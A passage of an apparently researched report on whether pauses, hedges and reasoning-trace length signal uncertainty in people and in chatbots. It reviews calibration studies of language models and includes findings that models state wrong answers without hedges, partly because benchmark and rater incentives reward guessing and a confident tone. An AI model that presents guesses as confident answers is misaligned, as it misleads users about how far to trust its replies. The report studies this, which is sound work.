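In another experiment, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that the reply came after either one second or five. The longer gap again lowered the ratings of answers and raised those of non-answers, as did a filler when compared with a silent pause. The length of the gap no longer depended on what the speaker knew, but listeners still relied on it. People can therefore misread even a human speaker's pause if something other than the speaker's thinking caused it.

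Swerts and colleagues showed 60 of their filmed replies to 120 students, who rated how certain the speaker seemed or, for non-answers, whether the speaker would recognise the right answer. The students did not hear the questions, so they couldn't judge by whether an answer was correct. Students who only heard the replies gave average ratings of 4.9 out of 7 when the speaker's feeling of knowing was high and 2.7 when it was low. With both sound and picture, the averages were 5.1 and 2.4. The researchers had picked replies from the top and bottom of each speaker's range, and milder doubts would probably be harder to detect. A person reading a chatbot's text also has no voice or face to judge by.

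These experiments show that listeners can judge how sure a speaker is. That helps them judge the answer only if the speaker's confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In the Tilburg study it was a fairly good guide, with speakers' feeling of knowing averaging 6.55 for right answers and 5.29 for wrong ones.

Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, found no significant direct link between hesitation and accuracy. They had 50 Turkish speakers think aloud before answering 40 multiple-choice questions. People who spoke less fluently, with more fillers, repetitions, self-corrections and silences, were slightly less confident in their answers afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in disfluency went with a drop of 0.08 points on a four-point confidence scale.

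This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because the task was different. Participants were reasoning aloud and, unsurprisingly, hesitated at least once in 96% of trials. They got only about 42% of the questions right. A hesitation partway through a long line of reasoning probably reveals less than a pause before a one-word answer.

### Doubt or tact

Hedges are harder to read than pauses, because speakers have more reasons for using them. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that speakers also use "uh" and "um" as signals, to tell the listener about a delay. But that delay is real, whereas a speaker can say "may" or "might" to be polite, without having any doubt.

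In a count by Youmans (2001), American English speakers used 39% of their probability terms to soften something awkward, such as a criticism or a demand, and not to express a likelihood (cited in Bonnefon and Villejoubert, *Tactful or Doubtful?*, 2006).

Their own experiment tested how people interpret "possibly" in a diagnosis. Psychology students in Toulouse recruited 810 participants, who imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each one, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully.

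The probability that people thought best matched the doctor's word averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness, although the word was the same for both. The difference seems to come from the motive people assumed. Only 17% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. Those who assumed tact put the probability at 71% for insomnia and 74% for deafness, while those who assumed doubt put it at 57% and 55%. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the difference disappeared.

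The evidence for this explanation is strong but not conclusive. Participants chose the probabilities before the motive, so some may have picked the motive that best fitted their number. The experiment also had no real doctor with a probability in mind, so it cannot show which reading was correct.

Research on speakers gives listeners some reason to suspect that a hedge is tactful. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes that almost all earlier work had studied only the people who hear hedges. In three experiments, *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* asked participants to communicate a probability by choosing a phrase from a list. Those trying to be polite conveyed a different level of risk from those trying to inform.

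### The numbers people attach to words

People who agree that a word expresses probability still disagree about how high that probability is. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the UN climate panel's 2007 report and asked them to estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

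Some participants saw only the sentences, while others could also click a button to open the panel's official key to its phrases. Two further groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. The table compares the median estimates of participants who saw only words in the sentences, with or without access to the key, and those who also saw the numerical ranges.

| Phrase | Panel's definition | Words alone | Words with numbers |
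|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When given only words, people interpreted the extreme phrases as closer to the middle of the probability scale, and their median estimate for "very unlikely" was no lower than for "unlikely". Interpretations also varied widely between individuals. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

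Readers may have misjudged the negative phrases partly because of the sentences they appeared in. To get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers rewrote four sentences, which created double negatives such as "very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue". A reader who misses the second negative will give a high number. Double negatives can't explain the low estimates for "very likely", which appeared in straightforward sentences.

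The key helped only a little. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each phrase allowed. Excluding "more likely than not", these ranges fell fully within the panel's definitions 6% of the time without the key and 14% with it. Printing numbers next to the phrase in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the definitions from 53% to 41%. When the researchers printed narrower ranges, participants also gave narrower ones.

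The problem also occurs outside the United States and in languages other than English. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, used 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers to the phrases doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme ones.

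### From people to machines

These findings suggest an argument about how people will read hesitation in a machine:

1. In people, pauses and hedges come from the same process as doubt.
2. Listeners learn the link through feedback, because they often find out whether a hesitant speaker was right.
3. People apply their conversational habits to machines.
4. They will therefore read a machine's pauses and hedges as they would read a person's.

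The link between pauses and doubt is well supported for short factual answers, where a difficult memory search can cause both. Hedges are less closely linked to doubt, since people often hedge to be tactful.

Listeners could plausibly learn the link from feedback, but none of these experiments tested that. They may instead know from their own experience what it is like to hesitate. People who learned from feedback might adjust once they see how often a chatbot's hedged answers are right, whereas people who imagine themselves in the speaker's place may keep assuming that it hesitates for human reasons.

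People also appear to carry conversational habits over to machines. *Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) summarises research in which people respond to human-like cues from technology much as they respond to other people. *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people hinted at what they wanted about as often with robots as with one another. These studies support the third premise only indirectly, because they cover hinting to a robot rather than interpreting its signs of uncertainty. With a car, people may draw on habits from traffic instead of conversation. Tian and colleagues' participants tended to think that a slow car was giving way, as a slow driver often is.

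Some roboticists are wary of copying human hesitation to signal a robot's uncertainty. In *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn that a machine that imitates people too closely can seem uncanny, though they grant that copying people seems the obvious choice for a humanoid robot. If a robot does seem uncanny, people may stop treating its pauses as they would a person's.

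By this argument, people will read a machine's pauses and hedges out of habit, as they read a person's, even if the machine doesn't work like a person. Whether they read them correctly depends on whether the first premise also holds for the machine.

A language model's hedges may partly signal uncertainty, since the model learned "perhaps" from people who often used it to express doubt. People often disagree about the subjects they write about hesitantly, so a model trained on their writing could hedge more and answer less consistently on those subjects. But the model also learned from writers who hedged out of tact, and from experts whose "probably" reflected the state of their evidence. It can repeat an expert's "probably" every time it answers the same question, and its internal confidence would then be high by the usual measure.

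Later training can further weaken the connection between a model's hedges and its uncertainty. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of the models' replies. A model may drop hedges from answers it is unsure of if raters prefer a confident tone, or add them to answers it would give every time if raters prefer modesty.

The premise is much weaker for delay, because a chatbot's delay may come only from computing time or network speed, as Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass point out.

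Chatbot users also get less reliable feedback than people who know each other. A user who asks about an unfamiliar subject may never learn whether the answer was right. Experience with one chatbot can be a poor guide to another that hedges differently, as with A and B in the worked example. The same could happen when a developer replaces a product's model but keeps the product's name.

### Predictions for hedges and delay

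If people read chatbots as they read one another, a hedge will lower their confidence in an answer even when the hedge is uninformative. They will also read "very likely" as a weaker claim than the climate panel's definition makes it, and different users will interpret the same sentence differently. Putting a number beside the word should reduce these differences but not remove them.

The effect of a hedge should also depend on how bad the news is. Suppose a user asks whether a symptom could mean a serious illness, and the chatbot replies "possibly". If the user thinks the chatbot is being tactful, they may take the word to mean a higher probability than they would for a minor complaint. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a machine that doesn't try to spare people's feelings should show less of this bias.

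Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass note that a delay can suggest either care or doubt. The user's interpretation should depend on the task, much as in the research that Tan and colleagues summarise. Someone who waits twenty seconds for the capital of Switzerland has little reason to think the extra time improved the answer, but the same wait may make a legal opinion or a travel plan seem more reliable.

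Listeners take a slow "I don't know" as a sign that the speaker nearly had the answer, so this should affect users differently from a slow answer. A user who gets a slow "I don't know" from an AI might rephrase the question and try again, but if a busy server caused the delay, they would have no good reason to expect a better result.

The two readings of delay have opposite effects on trust, so an experiment that mixes factual questions with complex tasks could find that waiting has no average effect, even if it influenced every participant.

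## Whether models' hedges track what they know

A chatbot's "perhaps" is useful only if the model writes it more often when it is unsure or wrong. Researchers compare a model's wording with an estimate of its internal confidence to see whether it hedges when unsure, and with an answer key to see whether it hedges when wrong. The two checks can give opposite results when a model is consistently confident in a wrong answer, because leaving out the hedge matches the model's confidence even though the answer is wrong.

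### Comparing hedges with internal confidence

Liu and Cohan made a detailed comparison of the first kind in May 2026. They used 13 models and 11 sets of questions, on subjects such as obscure facts, school science and reading comprehension. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question in a sentence or two, following a prompt that asks it to hedge.
2. A second model picks out the hedge in each sentence. A sentence without one goes into a category called "no hedge", and the researchers discard sentences with several.
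3. The first model answers the same question 20 more times, and a third model judges whether each new answer contradicts the original sentence. An unclear case counts as half a contradiction.
4. For each hedge, the researchers average the model's confidence over all the sentences that contain it.

In symbols, the average for a hedge *E* is

C(*E*) = (1 / *S*) × Σ conf(*s*)

where the sum runs over the *S* sentences that contain *E*. If four of the 20 new answers contradict a sentence, its confidence is 0.8. If "likely" appears in three sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, its average is 0.8. Each model has a separate average for each task.

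Earlier studies tested whether a model's wording gives human readers the right impression of its confidence, a property called faithfulness. To measure it, researchers have a judge model score how decisive each sentence sounds, from 0 to 1. The judge that Liu and Cohan used gave sentences with "likely" an average of 0.71, close to the 0.70 that people typically assign to the word. An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence, so a model that says "likely" with a confidence of 1.0 scores 0.71. The overall score weights every level of confidence equally, so that a model that is nearly always sure can't score well by never hedging.

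Models did poorly in those studies, but they might still have used hedges consistently in their own way, such as writing "perhaps" only when confident. Liu and Cohan's averages test for such habits.

### One hedge, several meanings

Liu and Cohan calculated the model's average confidence when it used each hedge in one batch of questions, then measured how far its confidence in new sentences with that hedge was from that average. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same task and 0.26 on questions from a different task. All 13 models did worse across tasks, with errors of 0.08 to 0.16 within a task and 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's hedges meant on one task would misjudge its confidence on another by about 26 percentage points on average.

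The averages for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, show how much a word's meaning can shift.

| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exam questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

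The model was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure fact. A reader who knows the science questions are easy can adjust for this, but people often consult a chatbot because they can't tell how hard a question is.

The small errors within a task do not show that the hedges are informative. If a model is confident in nearly all its science answers, any hedge will predict its confidence well, because that confidence barely varies. On most tasks, the models' confidence in individual answers ranged from 0 to 1, but average confidence differed little from one hedge to another, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of the mean.

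Liu and Cohan also ranked each model's hedges by average confidence and checked whether the order was the same from task to task. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 means the order was the same in every task and 0 means there was no relation. They then recalculated it without the "no hedge" category.

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Ranking with "no hedge" | Ranking without it |
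|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median dropped from 0.77 to 0.39. Much of the stable signal therefore comes from whether a model hedges at all, and much less from which hedge it chooses. Readers have some reason to treat a hedged sentence as less certain than a plain one, but little reason to assume that "presumably" and "apparently" signal different levels of certainty.

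Some of the most common hedges are more informative than the correlations suggest. Of six common hedges that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B, "possibly" had the lowest or joint-lowest average on nine of the 11 tasks. So the difference between "probably" and "possibly" may be meaningful, even if most finer distinctions are not.

The prompt limits how far these results apply to everyday use. The researchers instructed models to express their uncertainty "by precisely hedging your answer" and to provide only the hedged answer. A model that obeys will hedge even when it is sure. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although its confidence was 1.0. Plain statements are the default in ordinary chat, but here they went against the instruction, so they may have signalled unusually high confidence. Yet on science questions, GPT-5's plain statements had a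 lower average confidence (0.74) than its "most likely" answers (0.81). The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum.

### Comparing hedges with the right answers

For most of the 13 models, the confidence behind a given hedge was higher on tasks where the model got more answers right. This pattern holds across whole tasks, so it doesn't show a user which individual answers to doubt.

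In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied individual answers to 142 factual questions from five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Without being asked to hedge, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges were about 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, compared with 1.5 times for Chatbot A in the worked example and 14 times for Chatbot B. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%. The measure of discrimination, which is 0.5 for guesswork, was 0.56.

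These hedges carried some information, but a user who checked only hedged answers would have missed three-quarters of the errors. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question in a version that left out who or what it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" To answer the second version, a model has to guess which chief the user means. If hedges tracked guessing, they should have become much more common. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39% to 52%. But the models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions, compared with 22% for the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 6% of attempted answers to the incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated the model's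 assumption.

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions. Either response is a clearer sign than a hedge that the model lacks information, so counting only hedges makes the models look less candid than they were.

Sadi and colleagues also found fewer hedges than they would have under a broader definition, because they counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. Their two raters agreed only moderately when they first scored the wording, then perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged qualifications. All five models were open-weight, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest commercial chatbots of late 2026.

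Terranova and colleagues provide evidence that models have information about their own accuracy that they don't express in words. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by its consistency over repeated attempts, its hedges, and finally the numerical confidence it stated. The researchers converted hedges to probabilities using native speakers' interpretations, so the comparison reflects how readers would understand the words. People interpret numbers more consistently than hedges, but a model's stated percentage can still be a worse guide to its accuracy.

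### Doubt in reasoning traces

Many models write out their working before they answer, and some products show users this *reasoning trace*. It often contains remarks like "I'm not sure" or "wait". Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, analysed 15,282 responses from 15 small open models to problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, some of them with images. Another model, GPT-4o, marked whether each response expressed doubt. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

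lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

In text models, answers containing expressions of doubt were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for answers without them, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. In models that also process images, accuracy was 16.1 points lower for answers that contained expressions of doubt.

Nyandwi and colleagues treat this as evidence that visible doubt is not a mark of good reasoning. But a warning should have negative lift, because answers that carry one should be wrong more often. By that standard, the doubt was weakly informative. It appeared in 30.8% of text models' wrong responses and 20.1% of their right ones, a ratio of about 1.5, the same as Chatbot A's.

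Models trained to reason at length expressed doubt far more often than ordinary models, but their doubt was a weaker sign of error. Among the text models, reasoning models expressed doubt in 49.7% of wrong responses and 34.9% of right ones, a ratio of 1.4. Ordinary models did so in 11.9% of wrong responses and 4.7% of right ones, a ratio of 2.5. A user who switches from an ordinary model to a reasoning model therefore has reason to give each expression of doubt less weight.

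Hard questions could explain a link between doubt and errors by producing both. To test this, Nyandwi and colleagues had the model Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. In the reasoning version, attempts with doubt were correct about as often as those without it, with a difference of no more than one percentage point. In the ordinary version, attempts with doubt were correct 9 percentage points less often. The reasoning version's doubt seems to have marked hard problems without showing which attempts had failed. That still helps a user decide whether to check an answer, but asking again and keeping the less hesitant reply doesn't improve accuracy.

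The link between doubt and error also appeared in larger models. Seven leading models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, and only their visible responses were judged. Answers that expressed doubt were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those that did not. These figures imply that the models expressed doubt in about half of their wrong answers and a quarter of their right ones. The experiment did not compare repeated attempts at the same question, so question difficulty may again explain much of the difference.

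Matching certainty to the strength of the reasoning had a far stronger link to accuracy. When GPT-4o judged that a text model's response did this, the answer was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20% otherwise. But GPT-4o could see the correct answer while judging, which may have influenced its verdicts. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that it rarely judged the certainty to be well matched when a right answer had faulty reasoning, so seeing the answer probably doesn't fully explain the link. A user who doesn't know the answer would find this much harder to judge.

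A model can also write words like "wait" after it has settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared the text before and after the point at which a model's answer stops changing. In three models, sentences opened with "wait", "but" and similar words about as often after that point as before it. Someone reading the trace might therefore think the model was still weighing alternatives after it had settled.

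What the model does after expressing doubt may matter more. When Nyandwi and colleagues had the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B make repeated attempts, it was right 27 percentage points more often when it corrected itself than when it did not. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses a similar idea in an uncertainty score that compares the hedging words in a trace with words that show the model checking its work. Unlike a count of hedges, this score distinguishes doubts that lead to a check from doubts that don't.

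### Putting a known probability into words

A model may hedge badly because it lacks a good estimate of its confidence or because it chooses the wrong words for a good estimate. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the choice of words by giving nine models the probabilities. Each model received 100 estimates of the chance of some event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. It picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, depended on whether stronger phrases went with higher values, with a penalty for phrases the model never used.

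GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its phrases were within 8 percentage points of experts' reference values on average, while most other models were off by 24 to 41 points. If GPT-5.4 hedges its own answers poorly, the cause is probably not a misunderstanding of what "likely" means.

No model did well at describing how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and all the models stuck to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the summary figures directly did not help, so arithmetic was not the difficulty.

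However, the low scores partly reflect the experiment's design. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers used a more conventional measure of spread. All the sets of estimates were also narrow, with standard deviations of no more than about 7 percentage points, so none warranted "completely uncertain". Yet a model lost points for never using the phrase. The models clearly prefer middling phrases, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they can't recognise great uncertainty.

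### Other causes of hedging

Models can pick up expressions of doubt by imitation. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of the model OLMo-3, built from the same base model, after each had been trained on example texts but before reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The version trained on examples of reasoning expressed doubt in 33% of its responses, and the other in 1%. Rewards for correct answers therefore can't have started the habit, and the example texts are the most likely source.

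Later training may reduce hedging on some questions and increase it on others. Terranova and colleagues note that the systems developers use to score replies during training tend to favour high confidence. *Demands Are All You Need* suggests that human raters may prefer cautious answers to controversial questions, though its experiment did not test this. Both could be true, in which case a model trained on such preferences would hedge too little about facts and too much about opinions.

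Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also discourage models from admitting ignorance, and Sadi and colleagues adopt this argument. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess is a better choice than abstaining. The test also gives no credit for hedging a guess, so developers who train for high scores have no reason to preserve the hedge.

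The way users phrase a request affects how much models hedge. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) put 100 questions, each phrased three ways, to three small commercial models, and a judge model rated the hedging in each answer from 0 to 4. On matters of opinion, the average was 2.38 when the user invited caveats, 1.59 when the user just asked the question, and 0.43 when the user demanded a straight answer with "no maybes". On easy factual questions, the average fell from 0.81 to zero.

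The user's demand amounted to an instruction not to hedge, and the models unsurprisingly complied. There is little reason to think their confidence changed as much as their wording. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered a question about the ethics of eating meat with a flat "no", then called its answer misleading because it had dropped the qualifications on request. None of the other 899 answers included such a comment. The experiment did not measure accuracy, and its factual questions were too easy to show whether a demand for directness also removes hedges from wrong answers.

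The subject of a question may also affect how models hedge. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found little support for their suggestion that models could have learned to speak more cautiously about medicine or disasters than about entertainment. Context affected how well the smaller models chose their phrases but hardly affected GPT-5.4, and high stakes had no consistent effect. They also cite research by Jackson and colleagues (2025), in which models were less likely to put a probability into words when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. The user's tone would then affect the answer even though the probability was the same.

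OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which has less authority than the rule against lying. The guideline does not show how OpenAI's models behave in practice. In Sadi and colleagues' tests, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave 80% of its wrong answers without a hedge.

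## Whether response time tracks a model's uncertainty

Chatbot delays are mostly a by-product of computing, but they could still indicate uncertainty. If a model writes more reasoning when a question is hard for it, the user waits longer while the extra text is generated. The length of the reasoning and the time needed to generate it also depend on factors unrelated to the question, so the wait may not reflect the model's uncertainty even if the amount of reasoning does.

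### From uncertainty to seconds

For a model that reasons before it answers, the time to first word is roughly

wait = (reasoning tokens ÷ tokens per second) + queue and network delay

The invented cases below show how differently the same question can turn out.

| Case | Reasoning tokens | Tokens per second | Queue and network | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, slow hardware | 2,000 | 50 | 0 s | 40 s |
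| Hard question, fast hardware | 2,000 | 200 | 0 s | 10 s |
| Easy question, slow hardware | 500 | 50 | 0 s | 10 s |
| Easy question, slow hardware, busy server | 500 | 50 | 30 s | 40 s |

The model is equally uncertain in the first two cases, but one user waits four times as long as the other. In the first and last cases, the users wait equally long for different reasons. A service may also store a reply and reuse it when someone asks the same question again. That person then gets the reply almost immediately, however uncertain the model was when it wrote the reply.

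The number of reasoning tokens depends on settings as well as on the question. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) describes how providers sell reasoning by the amount. OpenAI's reasoning models take an effort level from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini has a similar setting. GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. A slow reply from GPT-5 may therefore mean that the software classed the question as complex, which is some evidence of difficulty but little evidence of whether the answer is right.

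These settings can greatly change how much text a model generates and how long it takes. According to *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort on the same task, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. Since providers charge by the token, the amount of text must have grown by a similar factor. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), turning on reasoning made some models more than ten times slower and sometimes lowered their success rate.

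Reasoning also makes up most of what these models write. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run. For GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next level. If the other costs stayed the same, the model did about 80% more reasoning on the same questions for a small gain in accuracy.

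A fixed token budget hides differences between questions. If the software stops all reasoning at 1,000 tokens, a question that needed 1,500 and one that needed 10,000 produce the same wait. Asking a model to limit itself is less reliable. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had trouble keeping to a token budget given in the prompt.

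### Whether wrong answers have longer traces

When the model and its settings are held constant, wrong answers tend to come with more reasoning. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general reasoning, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level knowledge and trivia. The median reasoning trace for a wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as for a right one, depending on the benchmark. But the trace lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The ratios also pool the three models, so some of the difference may come from one model writing more than another.

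Braun and colleagues tested how well trace length separates right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.686 on average, so in nearly a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the longer trace. The spontaneous hedges that Sadi and colleagues studied scored 0.56 on the same scale, although with different models and questions.

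The length of a model's reasoning trace can signal uncertainty about as well as the confidence the model states. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared the two signals in six reasoning models on ten sets of questions and found that their average scores were within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other. Adding the two together did better than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons with the larger models, so length carries some information that stated confidence doesn't.

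The score varies widely by task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open-weight models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, length scored between 0.838 and 0.929. For each model, the score was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on four other benchmarks combined. Length scored higher on open-ended mathematics (0.757 to 0.965) than on multiple-choice questions (0.521 to 0.798).

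Guessing probably explains part of that gap. A model that picks the right option by luck may have been as uncertain as one that picks a wrong option, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the output. Althoubi estimates that 53% of one small model's right answers to a set of hard science questions were lucky guesses. By that estimate, no measure taken from the model's output could have scored above 0.735 on those questions.

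Devic and colleagues and Althoubi disagree about what causes the link between a response's length and its accuracy. Devic and colleagues attribute it to reasoning training, because they found that length was a poor indicator of a model's accuracy before that training. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found similar averages on MATH-500, 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest score. Althoubi attributes the conflicting results to the questions, because length varies much more on open-ended mathematics than on the mostly factual and multiple-choice questions that Devic and colleagues used.

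Althoubi's evidence is stronger on this point, because the comparison holds everything about the model constant except the reasoning. But for someone waiting for a reply, only hidden reasoning delays the first word. A model without a separate reasoning stage writes its working in the answer itself, so a hard problem produces a long answer that starts promptly.

All these scores compare length with accuracy, and length's link with internal confidence is less clear. Devic and colleagues found that length and stated confidence were only loosely related. Reasoning can also make a model's mistakes more consistent. When Althoubi asked Qwen3-8B the same MATH-500 problem repeatedly, the chance that two wrong answers agreed was 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.509 with it on. A model could therefore write a long trace every time and keep reaching the same wrong answer. Its internal confidence would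 then be high by the usual measure, and the length of the trace would be a better warning of the error.

### The same length in different models

A long trace is a much worse sign for accuracy in some models than in others. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models each attempt 150 MATH-500 problems three times. They sorted each model's 450 attempts by length into ten equal groups and measured each group's accuracy. The last two columns of the table are derived from these accuracies.

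| Model | Accuracy in best tenth | Accuracy in ninth tenth | Accuracy in longest tenth | Share of wrong answers in longest fifth | Share of right answers in longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 62% | 44% | 46% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91% | 51% | 24% | 43% | 11% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 67% | 73% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 69% | 84% | 25% | 19% |

DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were about 3.5 times as likely as its right ones to have a trace in the longest fifth. For this model, a long trace is therefore a better warning of error than most of the hedges in the previous section. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the ratio was only 1.3.

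Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% in the second-shortest tenth of traces to 69% in the ninth, then recovered to 84% in the longest tenth. Zhai and colleagues describe the effect as essentially absent in Qwen3 because of that last figure, but with 45 attempts in each group, the recovery could be partly chance. Short traces were informative for this model even though long ones were not, since it got 87 of 90 attempts (97%) right in the shortest fifth, compared with 81% overall. DeepSeek-R1's very shortest traces were right 80% of the time, about the same as its average.

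The models also differ in what counts as a long trace. A trace of about 2,500 words was among DeepSeek-R1's longest but close to the middle of the range for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 writes unusually long traces when it has difficulty, while Qwen3's long traces are a matter of style.

The trace lengths are in some doubt because Zhai and colleagues report a limit of 8,192 tokens, yet the longest tenth of Qwen3's traces averages 8,898 words, which would not fit. It is unclear whether a limit cut off some of the longest attempts before they reached an answer, which would have made long traces look worse than they were.

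### Length without doubt

Much of a trace may be unnecessary to reach the answer. Zhai and colleagues took traces that had led to right answers, cut them off after each step in turn, and made the model answer at once. On average, the last 61% to 93% of the steps were unnecessary. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces.

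They trace this to training that rewards right answers and ignores length. If another step might help and carries no penalty, nothing in the training favors stopping. Their proof that this makes endless reasoning optimal relies on the simplifying assumption that extra steps never do harm. Marjanović and colleagues, however, found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped when it reasoned beyond a certain length, which varied by problem.

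An unnecessary step can still reflect uncertainty, since a model may check an answer because it is unsure. Other experiments changed response length directly. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers discouraged a small model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy. At 50 tokens a second, that would shorten the wait by 20 seconds.

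Braun and colleagues instead padded the reasoning. They put 24 easy questions, such as the colour of snow, to the model Gemma 4 and replaced its reasoning with a sequence of numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on). They made the sequence up to 20,000 tokens long and checked that the model still gave the same answer. At 50 tokens a second, the longest sequence would delay the answer by nearly seven minutes. Models don't normally count like this on their own, so the experiment shows only that length can grow without any new reason for doubt.

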